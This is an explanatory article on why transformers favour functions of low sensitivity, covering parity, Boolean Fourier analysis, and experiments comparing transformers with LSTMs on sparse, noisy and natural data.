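# Sensitivity bias in transformers and the difficulty of labels that flip with small input changes

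## Parity, sensitivity and how a transformer reads its input

A permutation is a reordering of a list that keeps every entry exactly once. For example, the permutation 31254 puts the numbers 1 to 5 in the order 3, 1, 2, 5, 4. Writing the entries in a row like this is called one-line notation. There are other notations, and the model in *PermuFormer* (2026) works with six. Every permutation has a sign, +1 or −1, which flips when any two entries are swapped. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, have trouble learning labels of this kind, more so than the older recurrent networks. Researchers describe this tendency as a bias towards functions of low sensitivity, where sensitivity is the number of small changes to an input that change the output.

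The sign of a permutation depends on its number of inversions, which are pairs of entries where the larger stands to the left of the smaller. The sign is +1 if this number is even and −1 if it is odd. The entry *signature of a permutation* on nLab, an online mathematics wiki, writes this as (−1) to the power of the number of inversions. The permutation 31254 has three inversions (3 before 1, 3 before 2, and 5 before 4), so its sign is −1. Swapping its first and last entries gives 41253, which has four inversions (4 before 1, 2 and 3, and 5 before 3) and a sign of +1. Swapping the 1 and the 5 in 31254 instead gives 35214, which has six inversions and also a sign of +1.

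Swapping any two entries of a permutation flips its sign. Swapping two neighbours reverses the order of only that pair, so the number of out-of-order pairs goes up or down by exactly one. Two entries that stand d places apart can trade places through 2d − 1 swaps of neighbours, with d swaps to move the left entry to the right one's place and d − 1 to move the other entry back. Since 2d − 1 is always odd, the number of out-of-order pairs changes by an odd amount and the sign flips. In a permutation of five entries, all ten possible swaps flip the sign.

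A swap has to change two positions, because changing a single entry of 31254 (to 31354, say) leaves a list that is no longer a permutation. Bit strings have no such restriction, and their smallest possible change is flipping one bit, so most of the theory concerns them.

### Counting the flips that matter

A Boolean function takes a string of n bits and returns a single bit. The Boolean function closest to the sign of a permutation is PARITY, which indicates whether the string has an even or odd number of ones. With the two outputs written as +1 and −1, PARITY returns +1 for even and −1 for odd.

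The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of single-position changes to that input that change the function's output. Average sensitivity is the average of this number over all 2ⁿ strings of length n. With x⁽ⁱ⁾ for the string x after a flip of its i-th bit, Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, put the two definitions as

s(x, f) = ¼ · Σᵢ ( f(x) − f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) )²

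asₙ(f) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σₓ s(x, f)

The factor of 1/4 is there because outputs of +1 and −1 differ by 2, and 2 squared is 4. A flip that changes the output therefore adds 1 to the sum, and any other flip adds 0. The squared form also extends the definition to functions with real-valued outputs, where a flip can change the output by a small amount.

O'Donnell (2021), in the standard textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, derives the same quantity from elections. The bits are votes, the function is the voting rule, and a voter's influence is the probability that their vote decides the outcome when everyone votes at random. The average sensitivity is the sum of the influences of all n voters. Dividing it by n gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the output, which is perhaps the easiest way to understand the numbers.

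The string 0110 has two ones, so its parity is even. Flipping one bit gives 1110, 0010, 0100 or 0111, which have three, one, one and three ones. These counts are all odd, so PARITY has sensitivity 4 at 0110. On strings of length n, PARITY has sensitivity n at every input, so its average sensitivity is also n, the highest possible for any function.

FIRST returns the first bit of its input. Only flipping that bit changes the output, so the function's sensitivity is 1 at every string, however long. Textbooks call it a "dictator" function because, if the bits are votes, the first voter alone decides the election. FIRST is the simplest sparse function, meaning one that depends on only a few input positions.

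MAJORITY returns 1 if the string has more ones than zeros. For the five-bit string 11100, flipping any of the three ones leaves only two ones and changes the output, while flipping either zero does not, so the sensitivity is 3. At 11110 no single flip changes the output, so the sensitivity is 0. Of the 32 five-bit strings, the ten with three ones and the ten with two ones each have sensitivity 3, and the remaining twelve have sensitivity 0. The average sensitivity is therefore 20 × 3 / 32 = 1.875.

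In a closely balanced string, about half of the possible flips change the label. The others either push the count further from the tipping point or move a tied string in the direction that keeps its label. Hahn and Rofin's text mistakenly gives the sensitivity of such strings as n. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), with Hahn among the co-authors, give the correct count in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. For an odd length 2m + 1, strings whose margin is a single bit have sensitivity m + 1. For an even length 2m, tied strings have sensitivity m and strings with m + 1 ones have sensitivity m + 1. The error is a factor of about two, so it doesn't affect arguments that depend only on how fast sensitivity grows with n.

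For longer strings, the average sensitivity of majority grows like the square root of n, approaching √(2n/π), or about 0.8√n. A bit decides the majority only when the other n − 1 bits tie. For odd n, lecture notes from Princeton give the probability of a tie as the binomial coefficient C(n−1, (n−1)/2) divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, and multiplying this by n gives the average sensitivity. For n = 5 the probability is 6/16, and 5 × 6/16 is 1.875 again.

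The fourth example, MEAN, returns a real number, the average of the bits when these are written as +1 and −1. A flip moves that average by 2/n. Squaring this and taking a quarter gives 1/n² for each bit, and the n bits together give 1/n. (Hahn and Rofin state 1/n where they define the function and 1/n² in a later passage; the first is right.)

| Function | Average sensitivity | n = 5 | n = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
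| PARITY | n | 5 | 101 |
| MAJORITY | about 0.8√n | 1.875 | 8.04 |
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MEAN | 1/n | 0.2 | 0.01 |

For comparison, if a function assigns each string an output by coin toss, each neighbour of a string has a different output from it with probability 1/2, so the expected average sensitivity is n/2. PARITY has an average sensitivity of n, and the other functions are far below n/2 when the strings are long.

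Average sensitivity doesn't show how much sensitivity varies between strings. MAJORITY has a higher average than FIRST, yet it has many strings where no single flip changes the label (12 of 32 at length 5), while FIRST has none at any length. Kövér and colleagues therefore look at the whole sensitivity profile, which records how many strings have each sensitivity from 0 to n.

### Every Boolean function as a sum of parities

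PARITY is more than an extreme case, because every Boolean function is a combination of parities over subsets of the input positions. We can write the input bits as numbers too, with +1 for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1. The product of all the entries is then +1 if the string has an even number of ones and −1 if it has an odd number, so PARITY is the product x₁x₂⋯xₙ. The parity over a subset of positions is the product of the entries at those positions, which is the constant 1 for the empty subset.

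O’Donnell proves that every function on n bits is a weighted sum of these subset parities, in exactly one way:

f(x) = Σ_S c_S · (product of xᵢ for i in S)

The sum runs over all 2ⁿ subsets S, and the numbers c_S are the coefficients. Average sensitivity can be read straight off them:

asₙ(f) = Σ_S |S| · c_S²

In words, multiply the size of each subset by its squared coefficient and add up.

The two-bit function AND, which returns 1 only for the input 11, makes a quick check. Its expansion is

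AND(x₁, x₂) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂

For the input 11 both variables are −1, and the sum is ½ − ½ − ½ − ½ = −1, which stands for the bit 1. The other three inputs all give +1. Each of the four squared coefficients is ¼, and the subsets have sizes 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the formula gives 0 + ¼ + ¼ + ½ = 1. A direct count of flips gives AND a sensitivity of 0 at 00, 1 at 01 and 10, and 2 at 11. The average is 4/4 = 1, which matches the formula.

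The derivation of the formula starts with flipping bit i, which changes the sign of exactly those products that contain xᵢ. The difference f(x) − f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) is therefore twice the part of the sum that involves xᵢ. The definition squares this difference, takes a quarter and averages over all strings. Squaring produces cross terms between different subsets, but these average to zero because the product of two different parities is the parity of some non-empty subset, which is +1 on half of the strings and −1 on the other half. For bit i, this leaves the sum of c_S² over the subsets S that contain i. Adding these sums over all n bits counts each c_S² once for each member of S.

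If the outputs are +1 and −1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, and average sensitivity is the average subset size weighted by those squares. PARITY has all its weight on the one subset of size n. MAJORITY on three bits is ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃, which has three quarters of its weight on single bits and one quarter on the full triple, so its average sensitivity is 1.5.

A related measure is the degree of a function, which Bun's lecture notes *Spectral Concentration and Learning* (2022) define as the size of the largest subset with a non-zero coefficient. Degree is cruder than average sensitivity. AND on 20 bits has degree 20, the same as PARITY, but its output is constant on all but one of about a million strings, so its average sensitivity is about 0.00004. Low degree and low sensitivity often occur together, but they are different properties.

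### From string to output

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments each bit is one token, and a permutation can be entered the same way, with one token per entry. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and adds a second vector, the positional encoding, which depends only on the token's place in the sequence. Without positional encodings, the network could not distinguish 31254 from 12345, because both consist of the same five tokens.

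The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers, all positions in parallel. The first step in a layer is attention, the only step that moves information between positions. For a position i, the layer computes a score aᵢⱼ for every position j by comparing a vector computed from position i (the query) with one computed from position j (the key). The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

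weight of j at i = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aᵢₖ)

The result at position i is a linear transformation of the weighted average of the vectors at all positions. The layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel and adds their results.

Because attention takes a weighted average, flipping one bit may barely change its output. If all 100 bits of a string receive equal weight, flipping one from +1 to −1 moves the average by only 0.02. But if the first position's score exceeds each of the other 99 by about 4.6, the first bit gets half of the weight, which helps in computing FIRST. The same gap on a string of 1,000 bits leaves the first bit with only 9% of the weight, so the gap has to grow with the logarithm of the length for the bit to keep its share.

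Next, the layer adds the attention result to the vector already at that position and applies a feed-forward network. This network works on each position separately, applying a linear map, replacing negative numbers with zero, and then applying another linear map.

Last comes layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position to a standard size. It subtracts the mean of the vector's d entries and divides by their spread:

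LayerNorm(y) = (y − mean(y)) / √(σ²(y) + ε)

Here σ²(y) is the variance of the entries, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It also limits how far the network can magnify a small difference. For example, with ε = 0, normalisation multiplies the vectors (0.001, −0.001) and (−0.001, 0.001) by 1,000. They become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are as far apart as two normalised vectors of this length can be. With ε = 0.00001, the factor drops to about 300, and it cannot exceed 316 for any vector, however small its spread. With ε = 0, the factor has no upper limit. Theoretical results about transformers and PARITY often depend on whether they assume that ε is zero or positive.

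The output is a linear function of the final layer's vector at the last position. Hahn and Rofin, like Kövér and colleagues, study encoders, in which every position attends to every other. Most language models are decoders, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

A recurrent network instead reads the tokens one at a time, updating a single state vector by the same rule after each one. It can compute PARITY for inputs of any length by storing one bit that flips at every 1.

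### Expressible and learnable

A function is expressible by an architecture if some setting of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) computes the function. It is learnable if training in practice finds such a setting. A researcher can prove that a function is expressible by writing down one setting that works. Learnability also depends on the initial parameters, the data and the path that optimisation takes. The standard example of the gap between the two is PARITY, which transformers with layer normalisation can express but regularly fail to learn.

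Both words need a stated input length. A setting that works for strings of 20 bits may fail at 200, and a proof about "sufficiently long" strings may not apply to the lengths used in training. For example, transformers learned FIRST reliably at moderate lengths in the experiments of Kövér and colleagues, but the same paper proves that almost every parameter setting fails to compute it once the strings are long enough.

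## How sensitive transformers are compared with other networks

"Low-sensitivity bias" refers to three separate claims about transformers. The first is that transformers with random parameters tend to compute less sensitive functions than recurrent networks do. The second is that when many functions fit a small training set equally well but differ on other inputs, transformers tend to learn a less sensitive one than recurrent networks do. The third is that transformers trained on real images and text react less to small input changes than other trained networks. The evidence is strongest for bit strings and most mixed for text.

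Much of this research goes back to *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022), which compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a widely used kind of recurrent network. To compare strings of different lengths, the paper divides average sensitivity by the string length n, so PARITY scores 1 and a function whose outputs are set by coin toss scores about 1/2.

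### Networks with random parameters

Even an untrained network computes a function, since it gives an output for every string. Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled transformers and LSTMs with random parameters, using 75 to 1,000 networks for each combination of settings. They estimated each network's sensitivity from 10,000 random strings, mostly of 20 bits.

The difference in sensitivity between transformers and LSTMs depends on how their parameters are distributed. When every parameter was drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers had very low sensitivity. LSTMs ranged much higher, though on the whole they were still less sensitive than a function that assigns labels by coin toss. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 gave the same pattern. Training starts from much smaller values, however. Under Xavier initialisation, a common scheme that uses smaller starting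 values in wider networks, both architectures had low sensitivity, with transformers lower than LSTMs.

With the uniform distribution, transformers became less sensitive as they got wider and as the strings got longer, while the LSTMs stayed highly sensitive even on 200-bit strings. Adding layers made both more sensitive, but 12-layer transformers were still far less sensitive than one-layer recurrent networks.

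The same paper includes a search for PARITY among random networks. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, Boolean functions on five bits, so a function picked at random has a one in 4.3 billion chance of being PARITY. Among 10 million small random LSTMs, about one in 30,000 computed PARITY, which is roughly 140,000 times the chance rate. Among 10 million random transformers, none did. The search shows that LSTMs produce PARITY far more often than chance and that transformers don't. It can't show that transformers produce it less often than chance, because 10 million draws at the chance rate would almost certainly contain no PARITY either.

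Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest a possible cause. In their random transformers, attention put nearly all of its weight on a single position. Transformers restricted to such "hard" attention can compute only functions that circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers can compute, and those functions have low average sensitivity.

We could learn little about trained networks from random ones if training could easily move a network to any function. Bhattamishra and colleagues propose a link between the two through a thought experiment in which "training" means drawing random networks until one fits the data. This search tends to find functions that random networks compute often, so for transformers it would mostly find functions with low sensitivity. Earlier work by Mingard and colleagues found that ordinary gradient training gives roughly the same distribution of functions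 as this random search, across a range of architectures and data sets.

### What networks do with strings they have not seen

A more direct test is to train both architectures on data that give no information about the remaining inputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues drew 1,000 random strings of 40 bits and labelled each by coin toss. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of that length, and the unlabelled ones have no correct answer. Flipping a bit of any string almost always produces one outside the training set, so sensitivity measures how the network labels strings it was not trained on.

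Transformers and LSTMs both started with functions of low sensitivity and moved to more sensitive ones during training. In a comparison of 100 trained models on each of 15 data sets, the transformers consistently had lower sensitivity than the LSTMs once they had fitted all 1,000 labels.

Sparse functions depend on only a few input bits, and they can be used to test whether a network gives correct answers. A parity over 4 of 40 bits has an average sensitivity of 4, compared with 40 for the full PARITY. Bhattamishra and colleagues also used majorities over 5 positions and random functions of 5 positions, which assign a random label to each of the 32 possible settings of those bits. In some experiments they made a fixed share of the training labels wrong and kept the test labels correct.

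| Task | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY on 40 bits, 30,000 training strings | fail to fit or generalise | generalise well |
| Parity of 4 among 40 bits, 30,000 training strings | generalise well | 100% on training strings, about 50% on new ones |
| Random function of 5 among 50 bits, 10% of labels wrong, ten data sets | correct on new strings in all ten | 100% on training strings, below 75% on new ones |
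| Majority of 5 among 50 to 200 bits, 10–30% of labels wrong | near-perfect on new strings | below 75% on new strings at the longer lengths |

When some of the training labels for sparse parities were wrong, the transformers' training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, such as 90% when 10% were wrong. A network gets this score if it has learned the true function and fits none of the wrong labels. The LSTMs reached 100% by memorising the wrong labels too, and their functions were much more sensitive than the target. Stronger regularisation (dropout and a penalty on large weights) did not help the LSTMs, which either still overfitted or stopped fitting the training data.

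A further experiment mixed both kinds of label in one data set. In its 15,000 strings of 30 bits, the first bit determined whether the label was the parity of all bits or of four particular bits. LSTMs fitted all the training strings, but on new strings they predicted the full parity correctly and were at chance on the sparse one. Transformers showed the opposite pattern on new strings, and their training accuracy stopped at about 75%, which is what a network gets by solving the sparse half and guessing on the other half.

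Bhattamishra and colleagues say explicitly that low-sensitivity bias does not explain the transformers' success on sparse functions. The two may be related, but the researchers don't know how transformers find the relevant bits or why LSTMs overfit. The transformers' advantage over LSTMs also has limits. With 1,000 training strings, transformers overfitted the parity of 4 among 40 bits in every run, although 2,500 could be enough. They didn't generalise well for 5 relevant bits among 100. Up to length 20, transformers and LSTMs both learned the full and the sparse parity.

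The result hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis comes from inputs of varying length. Bhattamishra and colleagues inserted a filler symbol at random places in the string, so the relevant bits were no longer at fixed positions. The function still depended on only five bits, but the gap between the architectures disappeared, with both doing well on short inputs and badly on longer ones. So part of the transformers' advantage probably comes from positional encodings, which make it easy to attend to the same positions every time.

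Sparse functions, which depend on few positions, also have low sensitivity, so these experiments can't show which of the two properties transformers favour. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, separated the two with an artificial data set in which every sequence contains two clues to its label. One is a marker token that occurs only with that label. The other is a group of common tokens, most of which belong to the correct label.

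In one version, the marker appears three times and the vote is 3 to 2. Replacing a single token can't remove every copy of the marker, but it can change the result of the vote, so a rule based on the marker has a sensitivity score of 0 and a rule based on the vote has a score of 0.29. In another version, the marker appears once and the vote is 12 to 5. Replacing a single token can remove the marker but can't change the result of the vote, so the marker rule has a score of 0.03 and the vote rule has a score of 0.

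Vasudeva and colleagues trained a single attention layer on each version, then tested it on sequences whose marker belonged to the wrong label. In the version with three markers, accuracy fell to zero, so the model had relied on the marker. With one marker, accuracy stayed high, so the model had relied on the vote, even though the vote uses many tokens and the marker only one. This is good evidence that low sensitivity, rather than the number of tokens, determines which rule the model learns, at least for one attention layer.

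They also prove that very wide transformers whose attention leaves out the softmax learn parities over small subsets at least as fast as parities over larger ones. The proof only compares subsets whose sizes are both even or both odd, so it covers parities of two and four bits but not parities of two and three.

### Images and text

Flipping a bit has no exact counterpart in an image or a sentence. One could replace a word with a random word, but that is often a large change, while a bit flip is the smallest possible one. Vasudeva and colleagues instead add a little Gaussian noise to the vector of one token, check whether the model's prediction changes, and repeat this for every token. Their score is

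S = (1/T) · average over inputs of (number of tokens whose noisy version changes the prediction)

where T is the number of tokens. For images, a token is a square patch. For text, it is the embedding of a piece of a word, meaning the vector that represents it. A score of 0.05 means that noise in one random token changes the prediction 5% of the time. The amount of noise differs between data sets (its variance is 1 for CIFAR-10 and 15 for ImageNet, for example), so scores are comparable only within a row of the table below.

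The other networks include multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected layers, and convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters over an image.

| Data set | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 0.0014 and 0.0050 | ResNet-18 (CNN) 0.083; ConvMixer 0.083; DenseNet-121 (CNN) 0.367 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothing | 0.0098 | CNN 0.045; MLPs 0.051 and 0.056 |
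| ImageNet, larger photographs | 0.019 | ConvNext (CNN) 0.034 |
| MRPC, pairs of sentences | 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
| QQP, pairs of questions | 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

The transformers have the lowest score in every row, but the gap varies a lot. On ImageNet, where the models came pre-trained, the CNN's score is less than twice the transformer's. On MRPC, the LSTM's score is 75 times the transformer's. On CIFAR-10, all the networks had similar training accuracy, so a worse fit to the data does not explain the transformers' low scores there.

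Image transformers cut a picture into patches, which might by itself make them less sensitive to noise in one patch. The comparison includes ConvMixer to test this, because it also uses patches but has convolutions where a transformer has attention. Its score is close to that of an ordinary CNN, so patches alone can't account for the difference between transformers and CNNs.

In the text experiments, the LSTMs were most sensitive to the last tokens of the sequence, which they had read most recently. The transformers were about equally sensitive to tokens at every position except the first, which holds a special token that gathers information from the whole text.

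These results for text disagree with an earlier finding by Bhattamishra and colleagues, who trained transformers and LSTMs on SST and IMDB, two collections of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. They measured how often the prediction changed when they replaced a word or added noise to its embedding. Sensitivity rose during training for both architectures, but the transformers didn't end up less sensitive than the LSTMs.

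Neither paper resolves the disagreement. One of Bhattamishra and colleagues' measures is close to the one Vasudeva and colleagues later used, with Gaussian noise of the same variance, 15. But Vasudeva and colleagues first apply layer normalisation to the embeddings, which gives the noise the same relative size in every network. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe no such step, and without it a network with large embeddings would look less sensitive than it is. The tasks also differ, since MRPC and QQP involve judging whether two texts mean the same thing. For text, two data sets support the claim about trained transformers and two count against it.

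### Robustness and flat minima

A model that reacts less to small changes should also cope better with damaged inputs. Vasudeva and colleagues compared two transformers with two CNNs on CIFAR-10-C, which consists of the CIFAR-10 test images with 14 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise, fog and digital artefacts. The transformers were more accurate on almost every kind of damage. But the four networks differ in many respects, so the comparison doesn't establish that sensitivity is the reason.

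They therefore lowered one transformer's sensitivity directly, either by adding noisy copies of the training images with the same labels or by adding a term to the training loss that grows when noise in one random patch changes the output. Both methods made the model less sensitive and more accurate on damaged images, mostly those with noise or blur. The result is more convincing for blur, because training on noise would be expected to help against noise. The experiment changed only transformers, so it doesn't show how much of their lead over CNNs comes from sensitivity.

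Lower sensitivity also correlated with lower sharpness, which is how much a model's output changes when its parameters are moved slightly in a random direction. Training ends at a minimum, a set of parameters where the loss is low, and the minimum is called flat if sharpness there is low. A linear model shows why sensitivity and sharpness might be connected. Its output is w·x, and for any small change to the input x, some small change to the weights w alters the output by the same amount.

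For the transformer on CIFAR-10, the loss term that penalizes sensitivity reduced the average change in output under parameter noise from 39.2 to 9.0. The share of predictions that changed fell from 53% to 40%. This is one model on one data set, but the result is consistent with a theorem by Hahn and Rofin that links sensitivity and sharpness in transformers on long bit strings.

### Modular addition

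A transformer can learn to add two numbers modulo 113, though after a long delay. The task seems hard for a model with a low-sensitivity bias because the label, the remainder of a + b after division by 113, always changes when either number is replaced with a different one. In an experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues, a one-layer transformer stopped improving on the training examples by about epoch 500 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but its test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 9,800 and then rose sharply. Researchers call such late generalisation "grokking".

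The input has only two numbers, and the task's sensitivity, counted in positions, is 2 at every input. This is the highest possible for two positions but small next to the 40 of PARITY on 40 bits. There are also only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. The result shows that a transformer can learn a function whose label depends on every position, but it gives little evidence about functions whose sensitivity grows with input length.

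Vasudeva and colleagues also tracked sensitivity during this run by measuring how the model responded to a small amount of noise added to the embeddings of the numbers. This differs from counting label changes, because a model that has learned the task can ignore the noise even though a different number would change its answer. Sensitivity to the noise fell steadily from about epoch 3,000, long before test accuracy improved. The overall size of the weights, another possible early sign, stayed flat until epoch 9,800. So the model's internal solution was apparently getting more robust during the thousands of epochs in which neither training nor test accuracy improved.

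### Noise in the inputs

Low sensitivity can help a model whose inputs become noisy only after training. If each input bit flips with probability p, a function's output changes with probability at most p times its average sensitivity. For FIRST with p = 0.05, the probability is exactly 5%, equal to this bound. At the same noise level, the output of PARITY on 20 bits changes 44% of the time, so its answer is hardly better than a guess.

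In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on noisy data. They computed each label from a clean string, flipped each bit of the string with probability p, and trained on the noisy strings with the original labels. They tested the models on clean strings, so a model succeeds only if it finds the function that produced the labels.

Transformers did far better than LSTMs on sparse majorities and parities. For majorities of 3 or 5 relevant bits, Peters and colleagues trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at each noise level, with 2,000 training strings. At modest noise, the best LSTM was worse than the median transformer, which came close to the best possible accuracy. For the parity of 4 among 20 bits, some transformers still found the function from noisy strings, while LSTMs almost never did.

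Parities, and majorities over an odd number of bits, are unusual, however, in that the best guess at the clean string's label is the function applied to the noisy string. For a parity of four bits, the noisy string has the same parity as the clean one if an even number of the four bits flipped. With p = 0.2 this happens with probability ½(1 + 0.6⁴), or 56%, so the noisy string's parity is the best guess. A network that minimises its error on the noisy data is therefore being trained towards the true function.

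For most other functions the best rule on noisy data is different from the true function, and it is usually less sensitive. Peters and colleagues derive how much less for a random function on many bits. Divided by n, the average sensitivity of the best rule is about

(1/π) · arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) )

This gives 0.43 for p = 0.1 and 0.34 for p = 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the random function. Noise blurs the differences between neighbouring strings, so the best guess changes less often between them.

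Peters and colleagues then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that depended on 5 to 7 of their 10 input bits, with noise levels up to 0.3. The transformers were nearly optimal on noisy strings and overfitted little. But they recovered the true function only when it was about as sensitive as the best noisy rule and about as accurate on noisy data. This doesn't yet show that the low-sensitivity bias played a part, because a network with no bias would also move towards the rule with the lower error.

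Isolating the bias requires a function whose labels are best predicted from noisy strings by a rule that is less sensitive than the function itself but hardly more accurate. The chosen function depends on 8 of 14 bits and returns 1 if exactly three or four of the eight are ones. With p = 0.2, a noisy string with two ones came from a clean string with three or four ones 52% of the time, so the best guess for it is 1, although the true function returns 0. The best guess matches the true function for every other count, so the best rule returns 1 for two, three or four ones. Its average sensitivity is about 2.6, against 3.5 for the true function. Over all strings, it is right 62.4% of the time on noisy data, against 62.0% for the true function.

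The two functions differ so little in accuracy that the data barely favour either, yet the transformers learned something close to the less sensitive one. The LSTMs also failed, but because they memorised the training strings. Peters and colleagues then added a term to the transformers' loss equal to −λ times the model's average sensitivity, so that a more sensitive model has a lower loss. (Their abstract describes this as a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula penalises low sensitivity.) With λ = 1, transformers could learn the true function, which is good evidence that the bias had kept them from learning it.

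The remedy worked only for a narrow range of λ, and it failed on the majority of 4 among 30 bits at p = 0.32, where the best noisy rule is much more accurate than the true function. The problem arises only when there is a lot of noise. In the experiments with random functions, the best noisy rule was usually the true function when p was below about 0.1, and natural data sets may never be noisy enough for the two to differ.

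### Whether average sensitivity suits language models

In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) object to average sensitivity as a measure of simplicity for language models, partly on the grounds that it has no natural extension from bits to real numbers, such as the entries of an embedding. The extension by Vasudeva and colleagues, for instance, requires choosing a noise level, and its scores depend on that choice.

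The mathematician Ehud Friedgut proved that a Boolean function with low average sensitivity is close to a function of only a few positions, though the number of positions can grow exponentially with the sensitivity. Haris and colleagues measured the influence of each token in three language models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B, on texts of 256 tokens. They put the theorem's limit at 1,024 tokens with at least a tenth of the total influence, but found only 5 to 10.

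That comparison is weaker than it sounds. In any model, at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total influence, so the count could never have come near the limit of 1,024. That limit is also larger than the number of tokens in the text, so any count would have satisfied it. The measurement does show that influence is concentrated, because five tokens with a tenth each make up half of the total. The first and last tokens had the most influence in all three models, and every token had some.

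Haris and colleagues propose measuring noise stability instead. Average sensitivity is measured by changing one position at a time, and noise stability by changing all of them a little at once. For an input X of independent Gaussian numbers, they create a second input Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)·Z, where Z is fresh noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar X and Y are. The noise stability of a function f is the average of f(X)·f(Y), which is high if the noise leaves the output mostly unchanged.

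On bit strings, noise stability has a simple form in terms of the coefficients c_S from the decomposition into parities:

Stab(f) = Σ_S ρ^|S| · c_S²

Average sensitivity sums a function's squared coefficients after multiplying each by the size of its subset, and noise stability instead multiplies each by ρ raised to that size. With ρ = 0.5, FIRST has a stability of 0.5, a parity of four bits has about 0.06, and PARITY on 20 bits has about one in a million. A function whose stability is close to the maximum can have only a little weight on large subsets, because those terms add almost nothing to the sum.

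Both measures therefore give an upper limit on a function's weight on large subsets. Haris and colleagues computed the two limits for subsets of 15 or more positions in texts of 256 tokens.

| Model | Limit from average sensitivity | Limit from noise stability |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Gemma | 0.043 | 0.0157 |
| BERT | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 | 0.003 | 0.0005 |

The limit from noise stability is lower for all four models, by a factor of two for BERT and more than nine for RoBERTa. Noise stability is therefore better for showing that a language model is simple in this sense. The comparison includes only transformers, so it is not evidence for or against the claim that they are less sensitive than LSTMs or other architectures.

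Haris and colleagues trained transformers on sparse parities with some wrong labels and saw the same progression that Bhattamishra and colleagues saw with sensitivity. A transformer with random parameters started out very stable, and its stability then fell towards the target function's low stability. The fall began well before the error on new strings dropped.

Haris and colleagues also added a term to the loss that favours similar outputs before and after some tokens are randomly replaced, which requires one extra run of the model per training step. On addition modulo 113, transformers with this term generalised after about 3,300 steps rather than 4,500, and the speed-up on sparse parity was similar. The improvement on addition is odd, because replacing a number changes the correct answer. They call the effect unexpected and leave the reason open.

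In next-word prediction on Wikipedia text, the term cut the number of training steps needed to reach 70% accuracy from about 4,000 to 1,000. The model had four layers and a vocabulary of 500 tokens, and it trained on 1,000 sequences of 20 tokens each. This set-up is too small to tell whether the term would have the same effect in a full-size language model.

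## Whether a transformer can compute parity at all

Transformers might fail at PARITY because they can't express the function or because they can't learn it. The first explanation is right for one-layer transformers of fixed size but wrong for deeper ones. Before this was shown, it looked plausible for some years, largely because of an argument in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020).

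### How far one bit can move the output

Hahn's argument starts from the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Its first premise is that the attention scores stay between −A and A, however long the string gets. A position has the most weight when its own score is A and all the others are −A, which gives it a share of

1 / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−2A))

On long strings this share shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With A = 5, one position can hold half the weight in a string of about 22,000 tokens, but only 2% in a string of a million.

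The second premise is that the other operations in a layer are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they magnify the difference between two inputs by at most a constant factor. Feed-forward networks have this property. After a flip, the vector at the flipped position changes by some fixed amount. Every other position receives this change multiplied by a weight of order 1/n, and the feed-forward network multiplies the result by a constant at most. In the next layer the flipped position still has a very different vector, but again a weight of order 1/n. The remaining positions may hold most of the weight between them, but each of their vectors has moved only by order 1/n, and so has their average. (The weights shift a little too, by an amount that is also of order 1/n in total.)

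The third premise is that the number of layers is fixed. Each layer makes the constant larger, but the number of layers doesn't grow with the string, so flipping one bit changes the final output by at most K/n, where K depends on the parameters and not on n. This holds as long as the network reads its answer from a position other than the flipped one, such as an end marker.

Suppose the network computes PARITY with margin m, meaning that its output is at least m for one answer and at most −m for the other. Flipping one bit changes the correct answer, so it must move the output by at least 2m. One flip can move the output by at most K/n, so m can't exceed K/(2n). For long strings, the probability that a standard output layer computes from this output therefore approaches 1/2.

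Hahn states the result in terms of cross-entropy, which measures how little probability a model gives to the correct answer. A model that gives both answers a probability of 1/2 has a cross-entropy of 1 bit. The theorem limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy, since an output of 0.0001 on the right side of zero still counts as correct. Hahn says he could not prove a limit on accuracy, because a result as strong as his theorem for hard attention would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory. He also notes that a transformer can answer perfectly on inputs up to any chosen length if its size or parameters can grow with that length.

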